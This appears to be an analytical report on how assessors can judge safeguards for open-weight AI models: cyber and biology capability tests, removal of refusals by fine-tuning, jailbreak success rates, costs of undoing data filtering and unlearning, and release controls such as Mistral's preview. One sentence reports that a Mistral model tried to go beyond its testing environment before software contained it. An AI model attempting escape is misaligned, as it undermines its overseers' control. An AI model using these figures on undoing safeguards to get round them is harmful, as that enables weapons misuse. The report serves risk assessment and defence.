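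The missing test probably matters less for cyber than for biology. Removing refusals cannot raise a model's score on tasks it never refuses, although further training in hacking might. GLM-5.2 refused some biology questions, so a copy with its refusals removed could be considerably more helpful in that field than the model CAISI tested.

CAISI switched off the classifiers and other protections around the closed models to measure their capability, and switched them back on to measure safeguards as the public would find them. Other assessors could copy this approach. A complete comparison would also test an open-weight model whose refusals the testers had removed against the closed models with their protections on.

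AISI did not report testing modified weights either. Its July 2026 study covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and refusals barely affected the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally declined a task, and the testers asked again. The slight underestimate that AISI acknowledges comes from not tuning its methods to get the best performance from either model.

AISI also reported costs, which affect how many attempts an adversary can afford. One long run through a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress in each attempt, and the extra attempts would make up for only part of that difference.

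Open-weight models kept improving over the summer. CAISI measures how well models can attack software partly with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a full attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month later, earned 32%, according to CAISI. The evaluators ran Kimi K3 with its own safeguards in place.

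CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model became publicly downloadable, which was too late to affect the release. A developer can avoid this by giving outside testers access before releasing a model.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On 29 September, five Anthropic employees published their tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). They conclude that the model can build complete cyberattacks without human help and that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. They also note that defenders can use the same abilities.

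Anthropic sells closed models in competition with Z.ai and has argued publicly for regulation and a slower pace of development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the company is also considering a stock-market listing. These interests are a reason to read Anthropic's report with caution, but the report has some independent support. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had published its own assessment, which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Because the weights are public, other researchers can also repeat many of Anthropic's tests.

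On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. On a private Anthropic benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two other open-weight models, scored zero.

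Anthropic also had researchers work alongside the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a session in which GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. In another test, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into a working attack. That took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

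Anthropic's researchers also modified the model's weights, which CAISI's and AISI's testers of GLM-5.2 did not do. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that this took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400. Afterwards the model refused only 3%, 2% and 12% of the requests in three standard sets of harmful requests. Its scores on science tests stayed about the same, and its scores on some of the cyber tests fell by only a few percent.

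Fasano and colleagues report that attackers can bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The 64% comes from giving the published model a deceptive prompt, and the 100% from the modified copy. A second method, which also left the weights unchanged, succeeded 92% of the time. These results show that someone could misuse the model in most cases without modifying it, though, as ITmedia points out, they come from different conditions and do not mean that every attack on GLM-5.3 succeeds.

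None of these attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This is the right comparison for an assessor because it matches what the public can get from each developer. The result is weaker evidence that Claude is secure, because attackers outside Anthropic can't modify Claude's weights and would look for methods suited to Claude instead.

The test was also mild because Anthropic's modification removed refusals but did not train the model to be better at hacking, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss study did both. Anthropic's modification cost less than half a percent of a $1 million budget. The results are therefore a better indication of what a modest adversary could achieve than of the worst case. Running the modified model is a separate obstacle because it needs a great deal of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware.

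### How a test can understate the danger

Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and developers and assessors can get a reassuring result just by doing it poorly. Small details affect it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used an answer format supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without that format. An outside tester who did not know about it would have underrated the model.

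The choice of tampering method matters in the same way. Dombrowski and colleagues found that one of their two techniques usually made the Llama models' answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while the other left them almost unchanged. A developer that tried only the first might conclude that removing a model's safeguards also damages its performance. An assessor should therefore ask which methods the testers tried and whether the modified model still did well on ordinary tasks, since poor results may be due to the testers' method.

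A test can also allow too few attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* at 2%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 50 attempts give a 64% chance of success and 150 give 95%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing for the same reason. OpenAI's researchers estimated from their results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this was feasible for a well-funded attacker privately searching published code for flaws, but would deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

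Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can tell which one worked. A hacker can run an attack on a test machine and see the result within seconds, but someone with 100 answers to a question about growing a virus may need weeks of laboratory work to find the right one. An assessor should therefore expect testers to allow many more attempts in cyber tests than in biology tests.

The third weakness is harder to correct because it arises after the test. Other people keep building tools for a published model, and these can make it more capable than it was at release. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI used a search product from the company Perplexity as a comparison because it appeared to be DeepSeek R1 with web browsing added. If so, another company had extended the model within weeks of its release. Better software around the model might also reduce many of gpt-oss's failures in the cyber tests,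 such as poor use of time and tools. OpenAI's researchers cite work in which models did better with software that tracks progress and divides up the task. When such tools appear, both kinds of developer can repeat their tests, but only a closed developer can then tighten its safeguards.

The developer can allow for this by leaving a margin. Let *S* be the modified model's score, *e* the amount by which weak elicitation may have lowered it, and *u* the improvement that later tools may bring. The developer should publish only if

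*S* + *e* + *u* < *T*,

where *T* is the score at which it would not release the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *T* is 60 and the modified model scores 48. It appears to pass easily. But if better elicitation could add 5 points and later tools another 10, the total is 63 and the model fails.

Nobody knows *u* in advance, but an assessor can roughly estimate it from older models. Since their weights are still available, testers can take an open-weight model from a year ago, run it with today's tools and training methods, and compare the result with its score at release. If the score has risen by 10 points, a developer that allows for only 2 should justify the smaller margin. The past gain might be a poor guide, particularly if progress in tools speeds up or an attacker has data that the testers lack. The margin should usually be larger for biology than for cyber, because biological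 capabilities stay dangerous for longer.

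## Training measures that could stand in for server-side safeguards

A developer that publishes its weights can't run a classifier on other people's copies, but it can limit the model's hazardous knowledge before release. Training data filtering removes hazardous material so that the model never learns it. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training are applied to a model that has already learned the material, and try to prevent anyone from recovering that knowledge, even by training the model further.

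Either approach could in principle serve the same function as the classifiers that stop a closed model from giving detailed help with biological weapons. Whether it does depends on its tamper resistance, meaning how much effort, data or computing power it takes to undo the safeguard. Refusal training has low tamper resistance, as Anthropic's modification of GLM-5.3 showed.

### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

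*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web and scientific text, and others were trained on the same text with documents related to biological threats removed. The models were otherwise almost identical, so differences between them show the effect of filtering.

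The full filter has two stages:

1. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological threats, then searched the training data for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in without further checks. About 92% of documents passed at this stage.
2. A classifier read the documents that the search had flagged. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. They kept the documents that scored below a set threshold and removed the rest.

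The keyword search takes little computing power but is crude, since a harmless article about hospital hygiene might name several pathogens. The classifier can keep such articles in the training data. It has to read less than a tenth of the documents, so it used only an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model. The share should be smaller for larger models, because training them takes more computing power per document while the classifier's work per document stays the same. A developer would struggle to show that this expense is grossly disproportionate to a risk of mass casualties.

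The researchers compared a strict version of the filter with a milder one. The strict version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8–9% of the total. The milder version used the classifier in the last phase of training and dropped about 5% of that phase's documents.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

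The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful subjects.

Filtering did not reduce scores on tests of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. But these were weak models by current standards, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original biology test. Filtering might harm a leading developer's model more than these small trials suggest. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered data gave the best results. Those experiments tested filters that select for quality rather than safety, so they don't show that removing hazardous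 biology would harm a large model, but they give an assessor a reason to accept that it might.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

An attacker can try to teach a filtered model the material that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their models on the scientific documents that had supplied the key terms. Each model read 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) over about 10,000 updates to its weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by methods applied after training.

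The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopaedia articles. This did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly wore away the protection from circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues describe their result as resistance to up to 10,000 training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret it as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and they estimate what that training would cost. O'Brien's team ran four attacks and reported about 17 hours on two high-end processors. If that was the total for all four, one attack takes close to ten processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 per processor-hour. If each attack took 17 hours, one would cost $170.

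O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone who can run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

The computing needed for fine-tuning rises roughly in proportion to the size of the model and the amount of text. A rough price for other models is therefore

cost ≈ $50 × (*N* / 6.9 billion) × (*D* / 305 million),

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 690 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to fine-tune on the same text, or $17,000 on the higher estimate. The formula is crude, since a larger model might need more or less text, and many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the cost. But both figures are far below the million-dollar computing budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker in its gpt-oss study.

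Finding suitable text may be harder than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues say the WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They think collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help, though nobody knows how good the material has to be. The need for good material would stop many novices, who can't tell a sound laboratory protocol from a bad one, but a trained microbiologist would find it much easier to collect.

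This obstacle largely disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models with up to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. Such models learn from proteins' amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The larger models became clearly worse at predictions about viruses but stayed about as good at most predictions about other proteins.

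Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost less than $80 even for the largest model, and most of the relevant sequences are in the public domain. Training only on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, also restored part of the lost ability to predict mutations in viruses, so an attacker may not need all the material the developer removed.

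Restoring the general ability to predict viral sequences took three to six times as much computing for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the one with 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues think filtering could become a substantial obstacle in much larger models. They also stress that they measured predictions about viruses, not the ability to cause harm.

### Why the filtering in gpt-oss had little effect

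To remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with tools it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had made a difference, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which did about as well on general tests but was trained without the same reduction in biology data.

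*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports on an experiment that trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing and gave them the same biology tests. If filtering biology text out of gpt-oss's training data had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini, but the two performed about equally well. The researchers concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. They also saw a possible benefit in this result. If twice as much biology text made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

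Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering and infer that success may depend on how a developer filters. Here the filter halved the relevant material, while in *Deep Ignorance* O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. That difference could explain much of the contrast in results, because important facts in biology appear in many papers, and a model trained on half of them may still encounter each fact several times.

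The gpt-oss comparison also provides little evidence about the filters taken from GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with a version trained without them. A developer that says it "filtered the training data" could have done anything from thinning out a few datasets to removing nearly a tenth of all documents, and an assessor can't credit the claim without knowing which.

### When the model can look up what it missed

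A filtered model may still understand hazardous material included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read.

Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the text, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

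This could be a serious weakness, since many people now use models that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a long project, in which a model could read hundreds of papers, pick out the useful parts and explain them to a novice.

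In the *Deep Ignorance* test, the researchers gave the filtered model the right passage. A real user would need the model to find the passage, recognise that it was relevant and notice if it was wrong, and the test didn't measure how well the model could do this. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than non-experts do, and think the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering would still make a model less useful to an attacker, though not by as much as a test without documents suggests.

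A developer can make use of this weakness on its hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a library of sensitive material only when it serves trusted users. This would let a vaccine researcher get full help without extending it to the public. It does not work for downloaded copies, because whoever runs a copy decides what to connect it to.

### Why cyber is harder to filter

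Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and works less well on general habits. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a model needs no specialised knowledge to be offensive or to comply with a harmful request. Filtering can leave a model unable to give dangerous help, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse, so it can't replace refusal training.

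Programmers use much of the same specialised knowledge that attacking software requires. To fix a security flaw, for example, a programmer has to understand the flaw and how someone might exploit it. A developer could remove attack tools and hackers' guides from the training data, but the model would still learn from source code, technical manuals and reports of fixed bugs. Removing those too would make the model worse at writing software. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work but could also be used in cyberattacks.

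Casper and colleagues find that filtering has been more durable when developers remove an entire scientific or engineering field than when they remove a narrow topic. A developer of general-purpose models can give up much of dangerous virology and keep most of its customers. In cyber, the equivalent might be giving up a large part of software engineering. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

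An attacker would also find it easier to make up for missing cyber data than for missing biology data. A model can practise on test systems, where a program can check automatically whether an attack has worked. OpenAI did something similar when it trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges. Restoring missing biology knowledge usually requires good documents or an expert who can judge the answers. The best argument for filtering biology data is that replacement data is hard to find, and that argument is weaker for cyber.

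Without effective filtering, little restricts cyber misuse of a published model except its refusals and the limits of its ability. The refusals may be weak even before anyone removes them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks. An assessor should not treat biological filtering as compensation for weak cyber safeguards. A developer that has removed hazardous virology from its training data may deserve credit on biological risk but none on cyber risk.

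### More precise filters and larger models

Most training-data filters keep or discard whole documents, so they either lose a useful article because of one dangerous paragraph or keep the paragraph along with the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models small enough for them to train from scratch would show little dangerous ability with or without a filter.

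The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for whole-document filtering. The model scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in unrelated subjects. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as reversing a standard unlearning method.

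Filtering can make refusal training harder, which affects ordinary users. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with word-level filtering learned this well, but the one with document-level filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. An assessor should check whether a filtered model can still refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

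Developers can also use the removed documents during training to suppress the knowledge they contain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text, but every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge then took 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it took only three times as much. The results for different sizes are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used a weaker form of suppression on the largest model.

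Even after a twentyfold increase, the attack on the largest model needed only about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the text used to train it. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, but that doesn't mean its filtering is stronger, because the two studies differed in subject, model size and what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions about biological threats.

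Teaching a model false information has been less successful. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote documents on biological threats to include errors, then mixed the documents into the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Another method concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the network, which the developer can cut out before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run then produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and one without the dangerous ability. A company could keep the first on its own servers and publish the second. Maiwald and colleagues cite July 2026 work by Roland and colleagues, who tested this kind of method on language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

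All of these 2026 experiments used models smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which are themselves about 17 times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. The trends across model sizes do not show clearly what would happen at that size. As models grow, filtering removes more knowledge relative to an unfiltered model. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover that knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. A developer of a leading open-weight model therefore has to test its own model rather than rely on published results from small ones.

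### Training against simulated tampering

Developers can also use unlearning methods, which try to remove hazardous knowledge that a model has already learned. One widely used method trains the model so that its internal representations of text on the dangerous subject move towards random noise, while those of other subjects stay the same. The model then answers badly on that subject, but the change is usually shallow. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of such methods.

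One likely reason is that the knowledge is still in the model. Further training may change the model's behaviour only superficially, and an attacker can undo that change without reteaching the subject.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method known as TAR, which tries to prepare the model for this attack. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on harmful material.
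2. It measures how capable the copy has become at the harmful task.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, while also training it to keep its ordinary abilities.
4. It repeats the process with other simulated attacks.

In simplified form, the developer looks for weights *w* that minimise

*L*<sub>ordinary</sub>(*w*) − *λ* × *L*<sub>harmful</sub>(*A*(*w*)),

where *A*(*w*) is the model after a simulated attack, each *L* is the model's error on a kind of task, and *λ* sets how much resistance counts against ordinary performance. The developer wants few errors on ordinary tasks and many errors on harmful tasks, even after the attack. Ordinary unlearning considers only the harmful errors of *w* itself, before anyone has tampered with it.

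The method's weakness is that a real attacker can use attacks the developer didn't train against. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods of this kind train against only a narrow class of tampering. Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both teams found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and that the protected models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive to run and delicate.

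Casper and colleagues report that researchers who propose defences often claim resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The best results Casper and colleagues know of from tests by other teams are around several hundred steps. A model reads several examples in each step, so an assessor should convert the figures to the same unit before comparing them. With 16 examples per step, as in *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 examples make 625 steps, so some claims may be closer to the outside results than they appear.

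Several hundred steps is a small obstacle for an attacker. At the rate in *Deep Ignorance*, where 10,000 steps cost about $50, an attacker could run 300 steps for about $1.50 in about ten minutes on two processors. For a model a hundred times larger, the computing would cost about $150, which is probably less than the cost of preparing the attack.

Methods applied after training can add to the protection that filtering provides. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models better resisted attacks that put worked examples in the prompt or interfered with their internal signals. Circuit breaking also stopped the models from using hazardous text that someone supplied, which filtering alone could not do. Someone who can fine-tune the model can remove this extra protection, but a novice using the published version can't easily do so.

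### What each measure can replace

The evidence supports partial credit for filtering against biological misuse and much less for the other measures.

| Measure | Closed safeguard it could partly replace | Risk and adversary | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data filtering | Classifiers that block detailed help | Biological misuse by people without the data or skill to retrain the model | Hazardous text that the user or a search tool supplies |
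| Suppression during training, added to filtering | The same classifiers | The same people, if results for medicine carry over to biological threats | No results from *DETER* above about 1 billion parameters |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Classifiers, for people who use the model as published | Biological misuse by novices who don't modify the model | Cheap fine-tuning, sometimes even for innocent purposes |

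None of these measures replaces usage monitoring, account bans or the ability to fix a model after release, and none can yet be counted as a substitute for a closed developer's cyber safeguards. Even good data filtering would probably only briefly delay a well-funded group with its own biologists.

Before crediting a filter, the assessor should ask what the developer removed, how it found the material and how much got through. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they filtered or how they judged its success. A developer can answer these questions without publishing the hazardous documents by describing the categories, the share of documents removed and the filter's error rates, and by letting a trusted outside tester examine a sample.

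The assessor also needs a comparison with an unfiltered model. Training a second full-size model could cost many millions of dollars, which may well be grossly disproportionate. A developer could instead train pairs of smaller models at several sizes, one with the filter and one without, and see how the difference between them changes with size. A low score from the finished model alone is weaker evidence, because a model may do badly on a biology test for reasons unrelated to filtering.

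The developer should then try to restore the filtered-out knowledge, using good data and the methods a capable attacker would choose. Stopping after a fixed number of steps can make a safeguard look stronger than it is, so the test should continue until the model matches the unfiltered one or the attacker's assumed budget runs out. The developer should report the tokens, processor-hours, money and expert time it used. It should also repeat the biology tests with the model given a search tool and relevant documents. Suppose a filtered model scores 30% on a test where its unfiltered counterpart scores 70%. If it reaches 68% after $5,000 of fine-tuning, or 65% with a search tool, the assessor should give the filter little credit against anyone who has $5,000 and the skill to use it, or who has a search tool.

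For tamper-resistant training, the most important evidence is a test by people who did not design the defence. These testers should be free to vary the settings and choose attacks the developer didn't prepare for, since Casper and colleagues warn that safeguards that appear robust to some kinds of tampering can fail against others. The test should also measure the model's ordinary abilities, because a defence that makes the whole model worse may lead users, and perhaps the developer, to abandon it.

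The cost of restoring the knowledge must also be weighed against how widely the restored model could spread. In the earlier hypothetical example, filtering had to remove about 97% of the help a model gives attackers to match the closed release. Even a perfect filter would miss that target if more than about 3% of would-be attackers could get a copy with the knowledge fully restored.

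## Controls on how and when weights are released

Data filtering and tamper-resistant training change the model itself. A developer can also control who gets the model, in what form and how soon. The table lists seven such controls in the order they apply, from the weeks before publication to the years after it.

| Control | What it does | Closed safeguard it partly replaces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
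| API-only period | Shows how people use and attack the model | Usage monitoring and rollback, until publication | Users who need their own copy must wait |
| Access for vetted users | Lets experts test the model with fewer filters | Identity checks and exemptions | Small organisations may not get in |
| Delay for defenders | Gives them time to fix flaws before attackers have the model | Restricted access to the most capable models | Everyone else loses the benefits meanwhile |
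| Smaller or less capable version | Leaves out some dangerous ability | Classifiers, for the abilities left out | Legitimate users lose those abilities too |
| Licence terms | Give the developer a legal claim against misusers | Usage policies and account bans | Strict terms can forfeit the EU's open-source exemption |
| Removal by hosting sites | Makes modified copies harder to find | Account bans and rollback | Safety researchers lose the copies too |
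| Watermarks and lineage tracing | Link a text or a modified copy to its source | Usage monitoring | Mistakes can implicate innocent people |

### Mistral Large 4's preview

Mistral used several of these controls for Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. It opened a public API preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Until then, it said, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* gave the planned release date as 27 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, 23 days after the preview opened.

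Mistral gave safety as a reason for the wait. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reported that Mistral planned to publish the weights after finishing safety tests. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, had told TechCrunch that the company would first work with trusted partners and governments so that people could use the open weights for defence, not attack.

Mistral also had commercial reasons for a preview. Its *Changelog* lists a half-price offer for the first two weeks, and some of the feedback was about the product. Stanciuc reports that early testers wanted more control over the length of the model's reasoning, so Mistral added two shorter reasoning modes.

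There is little evidence that the preview made the model safer. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral conceded the model could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly. In Mistral's own tests, the preview version refused 95% of malicious cyber requests and the published version refused 97%. These figures apply only to unmodified models. GLM-5.3 refused 87% in the same tests, but Anthropic had already removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for a few thousand dollars.

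The published model also differed somewhat from the previewed one because Mistral trained it for three more weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, rose from 28% to 41%, so testers who finished in the first week had examined a weaker model. An assessor should ask whether Mistral repeated the tests for dangerous capabilities on the final version.

Other open-weight developers have also left a gap between releasing or announcing a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot planned a gap of 11 days for Kimi K3. The American start-up Reflection announced its model Beam on 5 October, during the last phase of red-teaming, and planned to publish the weights that month, according to *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026).

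### What three weeks of monitoring can reveal

Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment as a way for developers to watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or release plans while they still can. This works best for common problems, because thousands of users will soon find an easy jailbreak or a fault like the excessive flattery in GPT-4o.

Rare misuse is much harder to catch. If serious attempts occur at random at an average rate *r*, and monitoring detects a share *d* of them, the chance of detecting at least one in time *t* is

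1 − *e*<sup>−*rdt*</sup>.

If monitoring detects half of all serious attempts, a 23-day preview has about a 32% chance of revealing any when there is one attempt a month, and about a 3% chance when there is one a year. Three weeks without a detected attempt is therefore weak evidence about the kind of misuse that matters most. Mistral also announced on the first day that the weights would follow within the month, so misusers had good reason to avoid the monitored service and wait.

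Users of an ordinary API preview can't test how a model behaves after someone modifies its weights, because they don't have the weights. Mistral's vetted testers came closer to such a test, since they could see what the model did with less moderation. But to train the model to be better at attacks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, testers need the weights or a way to fine-tune the model on Mistral's servers.

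Stock told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts, CNA reports. This is useful to learn before the weights are published, because afterwards containment depends on whoever runs each copy. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports Mistral's warning that the same is true of any filters it improved on its API during the preview.

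Three weeks is also short for outside testing. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model became downloadable. At the same speed, it would have finished assessing Mistral's preview model one day before the weights came out, leaving almost no time to fix anything.

A preview can replace a closed developer's power to withdraw a model only if a bad result would delay the release of the weights. Mistral named a release date before its partners had finished testing. It might still have delayed the release over a serious finding, but a written rule about which findings would stop the release would be better evidence of that than the preview.

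### Vetted users and a head start for defenders

Closed developers give vetted users more access than the public gets, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An open-weight developer can do the same before it publishes a model's weights, and can continue afterwards with a version it does not publish. For example, News.at reports that selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense get a specialised variant of Mistral Large 4.

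A developer can end vetted users' access to an API, but it cannot take back files it has given them. If 100 organisations receive the weights and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

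Early access for defenders helps if they can act on it in time. Suppose defenders get a new model three weeks before attackers do, and it finds a set of software flaws on the first day. If the owners fix half of the remaining flaws every week, about 13% are still open when attackers get the model. If fixing half takes eight weeks, 77% are still open. A developer should therefore set the delay by how long repairs take, not just by how quickly flaws can be found. Biological defence usually needs far longer, since three weeks' warning is little help in developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment.

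The head start is also worth less if attackers already have an equally good model. In Mistral's own chart of scores on a public index of cyber ability, Mistral Large 4 scores 51%, behind two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. By that measure, withholding Mistral Large 4 for three weeks kept little from attackers, but the index tests how well models find and repair flaws rather than how well they attack. GLM-5.3 scores only 36% on it, although in September CAISI had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. An assessor would need to compare the models' offensive ability before deciding that the delay was pointless.

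### Publishing a smaller model

A developer can keep its best model on its own servers and publish a weaker one, as Google DeepMind does with Gemini and Gemma. A developer can also publish progressively larger versions of a model. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, then two larger versions, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. During those months, it looked for signs of misuse.

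Unlike most of the other controls, releasing a smaller model and withholding the larger one does not depend on anyone's cooperation after release. Someone who wants to misuse the smaller model can remove its refusals but cannot easily add the missing ability. But the protection lasts only until someone else publishes a model comparable to the withheld one. In August 2019, two graduate students released their own copy of the full-sized GPT-2, about three months before OpenAI did. Training a leading model now costs far more than two students could pay, but rival companies can afford it.

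A model's size is only a rough guide to its danger. A small model trained well in biology could help an attacker more than a large one without that training, so the developer still has to test the version it plans to publish. It should also check whether outsiders could make the small model as capable as the large one by training it on the large one's answers.

### What licences can enforce

A licence is a contract, so to enforce it the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and persuade a court with power over that person to act. This can work against a company with customers and assets. It is unlikely to stop an anonymous criminal, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter someone planning a mass killing.

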